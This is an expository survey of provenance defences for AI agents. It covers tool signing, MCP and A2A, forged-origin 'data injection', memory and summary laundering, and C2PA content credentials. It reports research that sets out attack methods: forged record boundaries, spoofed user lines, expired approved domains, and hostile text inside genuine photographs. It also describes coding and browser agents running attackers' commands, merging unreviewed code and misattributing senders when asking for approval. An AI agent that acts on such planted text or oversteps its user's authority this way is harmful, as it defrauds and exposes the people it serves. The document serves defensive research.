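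Most of the protection against hidden instructions therefore came from a model that reads the text and has the weaknesses of any classifier. Lee and colleagues tested the defence against an adaptive attacker who knew the checking model's prompt and could see which attempts worked. The attacker got 15 of 16 malicious descriptions past it, usually after one rewrite, by moving the deception into the tool's name, which the model did not check. They propose holding back every tool call until the system has validated all the text the agent can see, but they have not tested this proposal.

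In another experiment, removing a page's malicious tool after the agent moved to a new page cut the attack success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the tool's output was still in the conversation. When the system also invalidated the labels on that output, no attack succeeded. This requires labels to stay attached to the text, as in origin tracking.

Properly fixing the shared-origin problem would require two additions to WebMCP. The browser would have to record which script registered each tool, because scripts can fake the information they give about themselves. The site would also have to declare which scripts may offer tools, since only its owner knows whether an advertising script is there just to show adverts. Lee and colleagues recommend both additions but did not evaluate them, and their prototype imitates the browser's record-keeping with ordinary page code.

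### Signed tools

Outside the browser, agents often get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each. The model reads the descriptions to choose a tool, so a description can contain a prompt injection. A server can also change a harmless description after the user has approved it.

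A signature can expose such a change. The January 2026 draft of *Tool Signing Specification v1* describes one scheme. Software puts the tool's definition into a fixed form, and the publisher signs it. The agent's software then checks the signature against keys it already trusts, without contacting anyone.

In the finance office, this would identify who published the payment tool and stop an attacker from rewriting the tool's description. It would not show that the tool does what its description says, especially if the tool runs on someone else's server. The claim in the refund email would also be as doubtful as before, because a genuine payment tool can still be used to pay a false claim.

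A tool's description can include hints about its behaviour, such as that it only reads data or that it may destroy some. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Under the protocol, clients (the programs that connect agents to servers) are supposed to distrust these hints unless they trust the server. According to the post, though, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install. Signing a hint would make its publisher accountable for it, but the hint could still be false. When a guarantee is needed, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment.

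Tool signing still appears to be an addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rather than a standard part of it. The MCP project's summary of its current specification, dated 28 July 2026, lists stronger authorisation but not tool signatures. Authorisation controls access to a server but doesn't establish who wrote a tool's description. The project has scheduled the next specification release for 30 March 2027.

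The most extensive proposal for MCP signing is *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft revised in August. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. *MCPS* proposes signatures on tool definitions and on every message, identity documents for agents, and protection against replay. These would wrap around existing MCP messages, so the core protocol would not change. The draft is intended to become a standard but is not one yet.

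Organisations that control both the agent and the server can use a simpler method, signing messages with a shared secret key. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies HMAC signatures, with single-use numbers to prevent replay. This method is less suitable for tools from unfamiliar providers, who would first need to share a key with the organisation.

### Messages between agents

Signing is further along for agent cards, which agents publish under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to list their skills and address. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that version 1.0 allows signed cards and says that clients should verify any signature they find, so signing is optional. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation notes that both software kits it covers already include functions for signing and checking cards.

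The checking software still needs a rule for which keys to accept. A card's signature can include the web address of the key needed to check it. If the software accepts any key it finds there, an attacker can sign a false card with their own key, link to that key and pass the check. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says that operators need a policy on which signers they recognise and what happens after a key is revoked.

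A signature on a card also doesn't cover the messages the agent sends later. Suppose a travel agency's agent tells the finance assistant that the department head has approved the refund. The agent's card may be genuine and the connection secure, but the agent could have taken the approval from the same fraudulent email. Signing each message, as Sharif proposes, would prove which agent sent it but not where that agent got the information.

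Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) identify a general form of this problem in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. Systems often grant permissions when an agent logs in and leave them in place after it has read something that should lower trust in the agent. The researchers want permissions to depend on the origin of what the agent has read, which is close to Biba's rule.

### When a genuine source turns hostile

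A genuine record from a company's own database can contain text written by a stranger. In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, an attacker could hide instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. Salesforce stored the text as customer data, and the agent followed the instructions when an employee later asked about the enquiry.

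O'Reilly, a technical publisher, reports that researchers spent about five dollars to register an expired domain that was still on an agent's list of approved web addresses. The list was meant to keep the agent from sending data to an attacker, but traffic to the domain looked legitimate because its name was still approved. Encryption would not have helped, since the new owner of a domain can get a valid certificate for it.

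The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for the agents' output. The researchers showed that customer data could be stolen, but these accounts do not report a known theft. The flaw arose because someone had approved an organisation, but the software could compare only domain names, and nobody removed the name from the list when the organisation gave it up. Any agent that relies on a list of trusted websites, as Untrusted Content Masking may, needs a way to detect when a domain expires or changes owner.

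A publisher can also sign malicious code without knowing it. In 2019, attackers broke into the systems that the American company SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network-management software. From March 2020, SolarWinds sent out updates containing the attackers' code. The attackers had inserted it before SolarWinds signed the updates, so the signatures were genuine and customers' checks passed. SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version.

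A similar compromise of the finance assistant's payment tool would pass every check on the tool's publisher. The supplier's signature would be valid, and the description could match the one the company had approved. A bank rule that allows payments only to accounts on the payroll list would still block a transfer to the attacker, as long as the compromised tool could not change that list.

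## How origin labels are forged or lost inside an agent

A mail server can correctly identify who sent an email, and the mail tool can pass the sender's name to the agent unaltered. But the model then reads that name as part of a longer text, some of which the sender wrote. If the agent later summarises the email or saves a note about it, the summary or note may not record where the information came from. An attacker can exploit both steps without breaking any of the checks on senders, websites or tools.

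### One email that reads as two

Suppose the employee tells her assistant to pay only the claims that the department head has approved by email. The assistant's mail tool returns a list of messages, each with a sender and a body. The mail system fills in the sender, but the body can contain anything. A fraudster sends one message whose body includes text formatted like a second message from the department head. The tool correctly returns one message from a stranger, but the model may interpret it as two and treat the second as the department head's approval.

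Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide the agent's data into a trusted part *D*ₜ, which the tool generates, and an untrusted part *D*ᵤ, which outsiders can write. Let *I* be the instructions and *A* the attacker's text, with ‖ again meaning that two texts are joined. The attack succeeds when

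LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ ‖ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ ‖ *A*, *D*ᵤ)

In data injection, the model responds much as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data, whereas in ordinary instruction injection it responds as if the text were part of the instruction, *I*. During data injection the assistant is still doing what the employee asked, so there is no foreign command for a trained model to ignore or a classifier to detect.

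Structured data uses certain characters to mark where one field ends and the next begins. A program can escape those characters when they occur inside a field, which means marking them as ordinary text. This protects older software because a conventional parser follows exact rules and never mistakes escaped characters for real boundaries. A language model only estimates where the boundaries are. Choi and colleagues tried several imitation boundaries that a parser would reject or treat as plain text, and each fooled GPT-5.2 in 36% to 43% of attempts on one common format.

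### Tests on models and products

The test of models in isolation has 157 cases. In each, a model receives a single tool result and a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events are in a calendar. The tool result is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, in 112 cases, and in the simplified page descriptions that web agents read in the other 45.

All six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were vulnerable. The attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON and 33.3% to 100% on web-page data. Every web-page attack succeeded against both OpenAI models. Without an attack, the models answered at least 81% of the JSON questions and nearly all the web-page questions correctly, so they could read both formats.

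The same weakness affected commercial products. Web agents often identify a button by its number in a page description. A product review that imitated an entry in that description could therefore make the agent press a different button, such as one that buys the product. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

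The coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI mistook a stranger's comment for advice from a project's maintainer and ran the command it recommended. They also accepted a record of a code review that never happened and merged the attacker's code into the project. ChatGPT and Claude attributed emails to the wrong sender.

Asking the user for approval gave little protection, because the request repeated the agent's mistake. Claude Code, for example, described the attacker's command as the maintainer's suggestion. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying what it would click. Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to all the developers before submitting their paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not yet replied.

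### Which defences stopped false data

To compare defences, Choi and colleagues extended AgentDojo with 108 data injections and ran it on GPT-5.2 with 96 user tasks, along with the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections. Without any added defence, instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injections 49.1% of the time. The model's training had taught it to resist almost all planted commands, but that resistance did not carry over to false data.

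| Defence | Data injection success | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL Normal | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL Strict | 0% | 36.5% |

Defences that look for suspicious content did worst. Prompt Guard 2 flagged about a third of the instruction injections but none of the data injections, which succeeded 50.0% of the time. Data injections still succeeded 45.4% of the time when a second model checked whether each action fitted the user's request, because the actions did fit. Progent's rules on tools and arguments stopped more than half of the attacks that had worked, but a rule can't catch a false value that it allows.

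CaMeL's quarantined model has to read the untrusted data, and a forged record can fool it like any other model. The attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time with the data policies switched off and 23.1% with them on in CaMeL's Normal mode. Choi and colleagues traced the small drop to what they judged a programming error, which they reported to CaMeL's developers. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, the code did not copy the untrusted label onto the new value. A false account number would therefore reach the payment step without a label, and the policy would not block it.

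Strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences on a value, stopped all 108 attack attempts. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 3%. Still, the design should stop every attack when the labels stay attached.

With the defence, the agent completed 36.5% of its tasks, less than half as many as without it. Some of that loss may come from a policy Choi and colleagues added, which also restricts untrusted data in the final answer to the user. Earlier tests of CaMeL with other models found smaller losses. Even so, the comparison is evidence against relying on training alone. It is also evidence against careless tracking, because one missing step in the labelling code made CaMeL's policies almost worthless.

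Random field names are a simpler, partial defence. The software adds an unpredictable string to each field's name and tells the model to trust only fields that carry it. In the isolated JSON test, this cut the attack success rate to 3% or less. In the agent test, it failed mainly when the attacker added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction the agent then included in a total, even though the item's field names lacked the string. As with signed prompt segments, the attacker couldn't forge the mark, but the model didn't always check for it.

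Removing all boundary-like characters from untrusted text also cut the attack success rate on JSON to 3% or less. But on web-page data, up to 26.7% of attacks still succeeded, and the method damaged legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths. On JSON, the models' accuracy without an attack fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

Another option is to have code read the important fields, so that the model never decides where a record begins. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence published in November, builds an index of identity fields, such as addresses, directly from the structured results of trusted tools. If the target of an action appears only in tool output, the code normally requires it to be in this index and absent from any free text. In the finance office, the code could accept an account number from the payroll system's account field but would reject one from an email's body. This relies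 on the tool's provider not putting attacker-chosen values in those fields.

Models have improved since GPT-5.2, at least at resisting injected instructions. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested one fixed attack text in three kinds of task. The attack succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 2.6% against Claude Opus 5, but up to 67.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The text was an injected instruction, and GPT-5.2 was nearly immune to those too, so the results provide little evidence about whether the newer models would still mistake one record for two.

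### Declared and verified sources

An agent can also rely on a false label inside a message even when the correct one is clearly visible. Han (2026) tested this in *The Envelope Layer* with messages between agents. The "envelope" is the information around a message that describes its origin. One agent, which was allowed to contact the target, asked it to install a tool that would send back a decoy secret file.

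The target's software put a label in front of each message. A weak label indicated only that the message had come through the Agent2Agent protocol. A strong label described the message as coming from a remote agent, being untrusted and containing instructions the model should not follow. The system prompt repeated the warning. In half of the trials, the attacker's message began with a forged line stating that the user had sent the message directly.

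Han ran 1,200 trials using three agent programs with five Chinese models. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse, which Han counts as a breach even if another safeguard later stopped the attack. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

| Agent program | Weak label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
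| OpenClaw | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

Without the forged line, all three programs had far fewer breaches when labels were strong. With the forged line, that advantage disappeared in Claude Code and shrank in Hermes. In OpenClaw with strong labels, breaches did not increase, and the small decrease could easily be chance. The effect also varied by model. In Claude Code with strong labels, the forged line raised the breach rate by 75 percentage points for one model and not at all for another.

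Han ran the conditions in sequence rather than in random order, and used one kind of attack that did not adapt. The size of these effects is therefore uncertain, but the direction fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking largely by style. In their tests, forged text that imitated a model's private reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they rewrote it in a different style and kept the argument.

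Han explains the result by distinguishing a declared source from a verified one. A declaration is just text, so anyone who can write text can make one. To verify the source, the receiver needs something outside the message's wording, such as an authenticated channel or a signature that ties the sender to the content. Han adds that the forgery problem does not arise once the source can be verified.

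Signing the strong label would not have helped, because the label was already true in every trial and the forged line would have stayed in place. Verification helps if code acts on the result, for example by refusing to install any tool unless the user has signed the request.

Strong labels also interfered with harmless requests. When a remote agent asked Claude Code to register a harmless calculator, adding the label cut the completion rate from 100% to 0% with one model and from 95% to 15% with another, while a third model was unaffected. OpenClaw completed all of the same tasks.

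In another 320 trials with one model, Han gave the agents a memory of how a similar task had gone. The breach rate averaged 40.0% with no memory, 81.2% with a memory of success and 6.2% with a memory of failure. In Claude Code with a strong label and no forged line, a memory of success raised the rate from 10% to 80%. Han put no origin label on these memories. An attacker who can write to an agent's memory may therefore not need to forge a label on the message.

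### Ranking memories by origin

Many agents save facts and preferences and look them up in later sessions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured what happens when some of these memories are false but carry the right origin labels. The tests used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long history of conversations. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short, ordinary exchanges asserting a wrong answer, for instance that the user has 15 playlists when the true number is 20. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of all memories.

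Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The system's screening, which caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in another test, rejected none of the 360. A false statement about playlists looks just like a true one, so a screening program would need the correct answer to tell them apart.

The system's other defence favoured memories from trusted sources when it chose which 15 to show the model. It gave each memory a score, which in simplified form was

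score = *wₛ* · *s* + *wₜ* · *τ*

Here *s* measures how similar the memory is to the question, and *τ* is 0 for an untrusted source and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The weights *wₛ* and *wₜ* determine how much each counts. An untrusted memory therefore ranks above a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 · *wₜ* / *wₛ*.

With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, that threshold is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the threshold to 0.544. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

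| Contents of the memory | No ranking by origin | Default weights | Heavier trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories and many harmless ones untrusted | 31.7% | Not run | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers untrusted | 85.8% | Not run | 4.2% |

The heavier weight helped when untrusted memories were false or irrelevant. The 70.0% figure overstates the benefit, because none of the harmless untrusted memories held an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. When the true answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of them. Most of the model's responses were then some form of "I don't know," which is better than a wrong answer but makes the memory nearly useless.

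A real assistant gets much of its information from outside. The finance assistant might save a booking change from a hotel's email to memory, but under the heavier weight it would probably never retrieve that memory.

Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the memory system, so these results are unflattering to its own product. The conclusion that no choice of weights would work is less secure, because it rests on the formula and on two settings, and a value between them might do somewhat better with other data. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted, so that a few always get through but can't crowd out the rest. Nobody has tested this on the system yet, and the attacker in these experiments didn't adapt to the defence.

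### Labels lost in summaries

All of these memories kept their correct labels because the system stored each exchange unchanged. Many agents instead have a model condense what they have read into short notes, which can lose the text's origin. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering and describes three forms. The agent may rewrite outside text as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, or an attacker may plant several copies of a claim so that they seem to confirm one another.

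In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's notes misstate where their content came from. In one of their examples, a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow, and the agent's note records this as the user's usual practice. When a small Qwen model wrote the notes for tasks based on AgentDojo, 99.0% of the notes made from malicious content presented it as the user's history or as something similarly authoritative. Only 8.3% of the attacks then led to a forbidden action, but the false notes remained in memory for later tasks.

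Once the summary exists, it is too late to identify the origin of its contents from the wording. On a set of invented cases, a filter that searched the summaries for signs of an outside source left the attack success rate unchanged at 86.7%. Asking the summarising model to mention the source in the summary also failed, with 96.7% of attacks succeeding, because the next model could read where the information came from and still act on the information.

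Xu and colleagues therefore store the origin in a separate record that the model can't edit. Their rule for a claim *q* drawn from sources *o*₁ to *oₙ* is

authority(*q*) ≤ min(authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*oₙ*))

A summary can't have more authority than its least trusted relevant source, unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation of that particular action. Code checks this before any risky tool call. In the designers' tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through, and nearly all the legitimate ones went ahead. Those legitimate actions came with a recorded confirmation, so the tests don't show how often users would have to be asked for one.

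The protection also depended on the origin records. When a fifth of them were missing, the system still blocked every attack but completed only 81.4% of the legitimate actions. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded.

Coding agents can also lose labels when they work for hours, fill their context and have to replace the conversation with a summary. Until then, the conversation is a series of separate messages, each with a field recording whether it came from the user or a tool. Some programs join these messages into one long text for the summarising model and write the speaker's name in front of each. An attacker can then forge a user message by putting a line in a web page that begins with the user's name and claims that the user has approved something.

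*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested nine coding agents with three models. In the five agents that join the messages, the summary recorded the false approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of trials. In the four that keep the speaker in a separate field, this never happened in 60 trials. The models and the attack were the same in both groups, so the difference probably came from the agents' code.

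In a live test, the open-source agent pi first inspected the attacker's program and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the program in three of six sessions, although the user had only asked what was next. It did not run the program in any of five matching sessions without the forged line. In about half of the attacked sessions, the summary kept the earlier refusal, which protected the agent. In another experiment, where the summary usually kept the refusal, only 1 of 40 attacks succeeded.

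Instructing the summarising model to ignore injections stopped only 13% to 25% of the false approvals. A check in code compared every statement the summary attributed to the user with the user's real messages, which the program still had. It caught 77% of the false statements and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content.

Dabirsiaghi also recommends escaping the speakers' names wherever they appear in outside text. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiment compared forged names with no names and did not test escaped ones. Choi and colleagues found that models often misread escaped characters as real boundaries, which gives reason to doubt that escaping would work. There is better evidence for keeping the speaker in a separate field.

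Louck proposes fixing a memory's authority when the agent first stores it, based on the channel it came through. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, however the agent rewords it. It can influence a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user authorises that exact action. Each authorisation is valid once, for a specific tool, value and amount, so an attacker can't reuse it for another payment.

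A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small version of this system, with three memories and up to two sessions, and found no violation. In a benchmark with eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against Louck's versions of existing defences and never against the new defence.

Under this rule, an emailed note saying that the department head has approved a refund would not release the money. The approvals database would count as one trusted source, and the assistant would still need a second trusted source or the employee's authorisation for that payment. Louck asks for two sources because the guarantee assumes that the channel was labelled correctly.

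## Content credentials for images, video and documents

The travel claims in the employee's inbox come with photographs of receipts and PDF invoices. A DKIM signature on the email normally covers these attachments, but it provides no evidence about their earlier history, such as whether a photograph was taken with a phone or made with an image generator.

Content credentials are signed records of a file's history, attached to the file. Their format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that grew out of earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to produce them, in October 2023. Adobe's editing programs and some image generators now attach them too.

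### From capture to signature

Under version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, which version 2.4 followed in April 2026, a camera first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which device captured it, when, or what edits someone has made. One assertion must be a hard binding, a hash of the file's content. The hash has to skip the bytes that hold the record itself, and it may skip other parts of the file.

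The camera then lists the hashes of all the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its private key. It attaches its certificate so that others can check whose key it used. A time-stamping authority, an independent service with its own key, can then sign the camera's signature together with the current time. Let *F* be the file, *E* the skipped bytes, *a*₁ the hard binding, *SK* the camera's key and *SKₜ* the authority's key. In simplified form, the record consists of

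*a*₁ = H(*F* without *E*)

*c* = (H(*a*₁), H(*a*₂), …, H(*aₙ*))

*σ* = Sign(*SK*, *c*)

*τ* = Sign(*SKₜ*, H(*σ*) ‖ time)

If someone alters a protected pixel, the file's hash no longer matches *a*₁. If they also change *a*₁ to match, its hash in the claim *c* would have to change too, and the signature *σ* would then fail. The assertions, claim and signature together are called a manifest, the technical name for a content credential.

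An editing program that supports the format adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. If it combines several pictures, it lists each as an ingredient. Later software usually can't recheck an ingredient, because the new file doesn't contain the original data. The editing program therefore checks each ingredient when adding it and records the result. Anyone who receives the finished file has to trust that the program did this properly.

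### What each result allows an agent to conclude

A validator is software that checks a manifest. It uses two trust lists, one for the organisations that certify cameras and programs and one for those that certify time-stamping authorities. C2PA defines three results for a manifest, each of which includes the one before, and a separate result for the file.

| Result | What the validator has found | What an agent may conclude |
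|---|---|---|
| No manifest | Nothing to check | Nothing about the file's origin |
| Well-formed manifest | The record follows the format | Nothing about the file's origin |
| Valid manifest | The signature matches, falls within the certificate's lifetime, and no check has shown the certificate to be revoked | Whoever holds this key signed these statements |
| Trusted manifest | The certificate also leads to an issuer on a trust list | A camera, program or service that a listed issuer certified signed these statements |
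| Valid file | The manifest is valid or trusted, and the hashed parts of the file still match it | The statements belong to this file, apart from any skipped parts |

The difference between "valid" and "trusted" matters because anyone can create a key and issue themselves a certificate in any name. Under C2PA's definitions, a manifest signed with such a certificate could be valid but not trusted. The specification's checking procedure is stricter and requires validators to reject a claim whose certificate doesn't lead to a trust list. Whether the validator reports the manifest as valid but untrusted or rejects it, an agent should treat the file as unsigned, unless the user has personally added the certificate to the validator's private list, which C2PA compares to an address book. Validators may add entries to that list only when the user asks, and an agent acting on an email shouldn't count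 as the user.

A trusted result still identifies a product more than a person, because C2PA leaves the identity of people and organisations to extensions of the format. The signer vouches only for the assertions listed as "created", not for those listed as "gathered", which the software collected from elsewhere. Code that takes a date or a name from a manifest has to check which list it is on.

For the refund, a trusted photograph of a hotel receipt would therefore show that a certified phone or camera app signed a claim that it took the picture, but not that the colleague went on the trip, or even that the hotel printed the receipt. The finance office would do better to ask for a PDF invoice signed by the hotel, with a certificate that names the hotel, because that would be direct evidence of what the hotel charged.

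### Hostile text in an authentic photograph

Content credentials were designed to expose false claims about where a file came from, but a prompt injection can work without any such claim. Suppose a colleague photographs a hotel's front desk, including a notice instructing AI assistants to send refunds to a new account. The photo is real and unedited, so the validator correctly reports a trusted manifest, but a model that can read text in images will still read the notice. A photograph of a screen showing a hostile web page has the same problem.

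The phone's signature covers the pixels but doesn't establish who wrote the words they show. An origin-tracking system should therefore keep the untrusted label on any text a model reads from an image, however good the image's credentials are. A trusted manifest can support narrower facts, such as the type of device. Code, rather than the model, should read these from the signed record, because the model could misread them, as models did with the senders of emails.

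Valid credentials also don't prove that what a photograph shows is real. Someone can generate a false receipt, display it on a monitor and photograph it with a certified camera. The camera's record of capturing the image will be accurate, and every hash and signature will match, because the cryptography only covers what happens after light reaches the sensor.

Credentials are more useful to the finance assistant when they give a reason to doubt a file. If a trusted manifest shows that an image generator made the receipt, code can reject the receipt or send it to a person without relying on a model to judge whether it looks real. A careful fraudster will remove the manifest first, so this check may catch only careless ones.

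### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added this kind of signing function to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within days, Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two of the cameras, had made one sign a picture it hadn't taken. He used the multiple exposure mode, which merges several shots into one picture. He found that the camera would sign a merged picture even when nearly everything visible in it came from his second camera, which had no signing function.

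Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported the next day. In the following weeks, Horshack went further and got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, rather than a photograph of a screen.

The false content entered before the signing step, as it did when attackers altered SolarWinds' software, and the camera put a genuine signature on it. Nobody had to steal a key or break the signature scheme. Whether a signed picture can be trusted therefore depends on every camera function that can change it before signing.

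After Nikon suspended the service, cameras that already had certificates could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificates. Nikon therefore emailed its users later in September to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued and that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof. This affected honest photographers' pictures as well as Horshack's picture of a pug. Nikon promised to announce the service's return on its website once it had solved the problem.

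Nikon's revocation of the certificates worked, but most people who looked at the signed pictures would never find out about it, because the widely used validators didn't check for revocation unless someone changed their settings. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack's signed pictures failed validation, as they should, when he forced the check. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to turn the check on by default.

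Months later the picture was still passing. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, gave an AI image signed by Horshack's camera to two validators that C2PA's certification programme had approved. Adobe's reported a valid signature and the other, Verifieddit, an invalid one. Neither mentioned the revocation. (They date the revocation to November 2025, though Nikon had announced it in September.)

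### Why a validator may skip the revocation check

The validators were following C2PA's rules. A validator can check whether a certificate is still good by querying its issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), but C2PA makes this query optional because it could reveal to an observer which picture someone is looking at. If the validator skips the query, the manifest can still count as valid and trusted. If the issuer doesn't support such queries, the validator has to treat the certificate as not revoked.

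The usual alternative is for the issuer to publish a list of all its revoked certificates. C2PA rules out these lists because they can be large and slow to download. Golaszewski and colleagues object that none of C2PA's security goals hold without a revocation check, and that lists protect privacy better than queries do. They seem right on both points. Lists are more private because a validator that downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate it is checking.

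C2PA offers a partial substitute. Just before signing, the software can query the issuer about the certificate's status and attach the response to the manifest. A validator may later accept that response, together with a time stamp, as evidence that the certificate was good at the time of signing. This works well for a stolen key, because pictures signed before the theft remain valid. It helps little with a flaw like Nikon's, which was present from the first day, because a response obtained before anyone knew about the flaw would still show the certificate as good.

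A company that runs its own agent can be stricter than the specification. C2PA defines separate result codes for a query that the validator skipped, one that got no reply and one that confirmed the certificate. The finance office could require that confirmation before it counts any credential towards a payment. The issuer might then learn that someone had checked a receipt, which is a small loss of privacy for an office that pays out money.

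### Dates, locations and files that expire

Golaszewski and colleagues also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using mathematical models of the messages to search for attacks. They found, among other weaknesses, that someone can replace the time stamp and the signature will still match. In the formulas for the record, the time stamp *τ* is computed from the signature *σ*, but *σ* doesn't depend on *τ*. In their demonstration, validators displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

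An honest time-stamping authority stamps only the present time, so the likely danger is an old file that appears new. For example, someone could resubmit last year's receipt to the finance office, which is a form of replay. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that the signer include time-stamped evidence among the assertions, where the signature would protect it. Until signers do this, a list of receipts the office has already paid is a better safeguard than the date in a credential.

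Anyone can also change the parts of a file that the hash doesn't cover. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left location data unprotected so that users could remove it for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its pictures, and an approved validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. C2PA has a result code for files where the hash skips extra parts, which an agent's code could use to ignore every field that the hash doesn't cover. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest a better way to remove private data, in which the person who removes it adds another signature.

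Genuine files can fail too. If a manifest has no trusted time stamp, the validator checks the certificate against today's date, so the file fails once the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State. The unaltered image passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a record could fail while they must still keep it. As with email, a failed check is a reason to look for other evidence, not proof of fraud.

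Sources disagree about how far certification helps. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* presents C2PA's conformance programme as ensuring that products "behave consistently and predictably". Golaszewski and colleagues found that approved validators contradicted one another, sometimes on whether AI had made an image. They attribute this partly to the programme, which relies on companies' own reports and doesn't examine the products or their code. At least for the validators they tested, the results are hard to reconcile with the Initiative's description.

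Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. C2PA 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but the researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Their harsh verdict is fair for a member of the public who sees only a badge beside a picture. An agent's developer is in a better position because they can choose one validator, fix its settings and decide which results count. The study examined validators, not agents that act on their results, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes those choices would prevent.

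### Stripped records, watermarks and fingerprints

The easiest way to defeat a credential is to remove it. C2PA does not protect against the complete removal of a manifest, which often happens by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip credentials. If the colleague photographs her receipt, sends the photo through a chat program and saves it again, the finance assistant may receive a genuine picture with no record of its history.

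An agent therefore can't treat a missing manifest as a sign of fraud. A missing manifest also doesn't show that the picture is a real photograph, because a fraudster can strip the label from an AI-generated image just as easily. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials. A consistent rule would be for the agent to handle the file as it would any other unsigned file, which in the refund case means checking the approvals database and the payroll records.

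C2PA supports soft bindings, which can recover lost records even after the file's exact bytes have changed. One kind is an invisible watermark, which hides a small amount of information in the picture itself, such as a reference to a stored copy of the manifest. Another is a fingerprint, a value that software calculates from the picture's visible features, so that a resized copy gives a similar value. The software can then look up that value in a database of manifests.

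Soft bindings tolerate changes to the content, which makes them more durable but also weaker evidence. A hash matches only the exact content, whereas two different pictures can have the same fingerprint. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes collision attacks, in which someone crafts a picture that matches another's soft binding and so inherits its history. The paper mainly covers a related problem, in which a file's manifest and watermark contradict each other. An agent's policy needs a rule for such contradictions, and the safe one is to count neither the manifest nor the watermark as evidence of origin.

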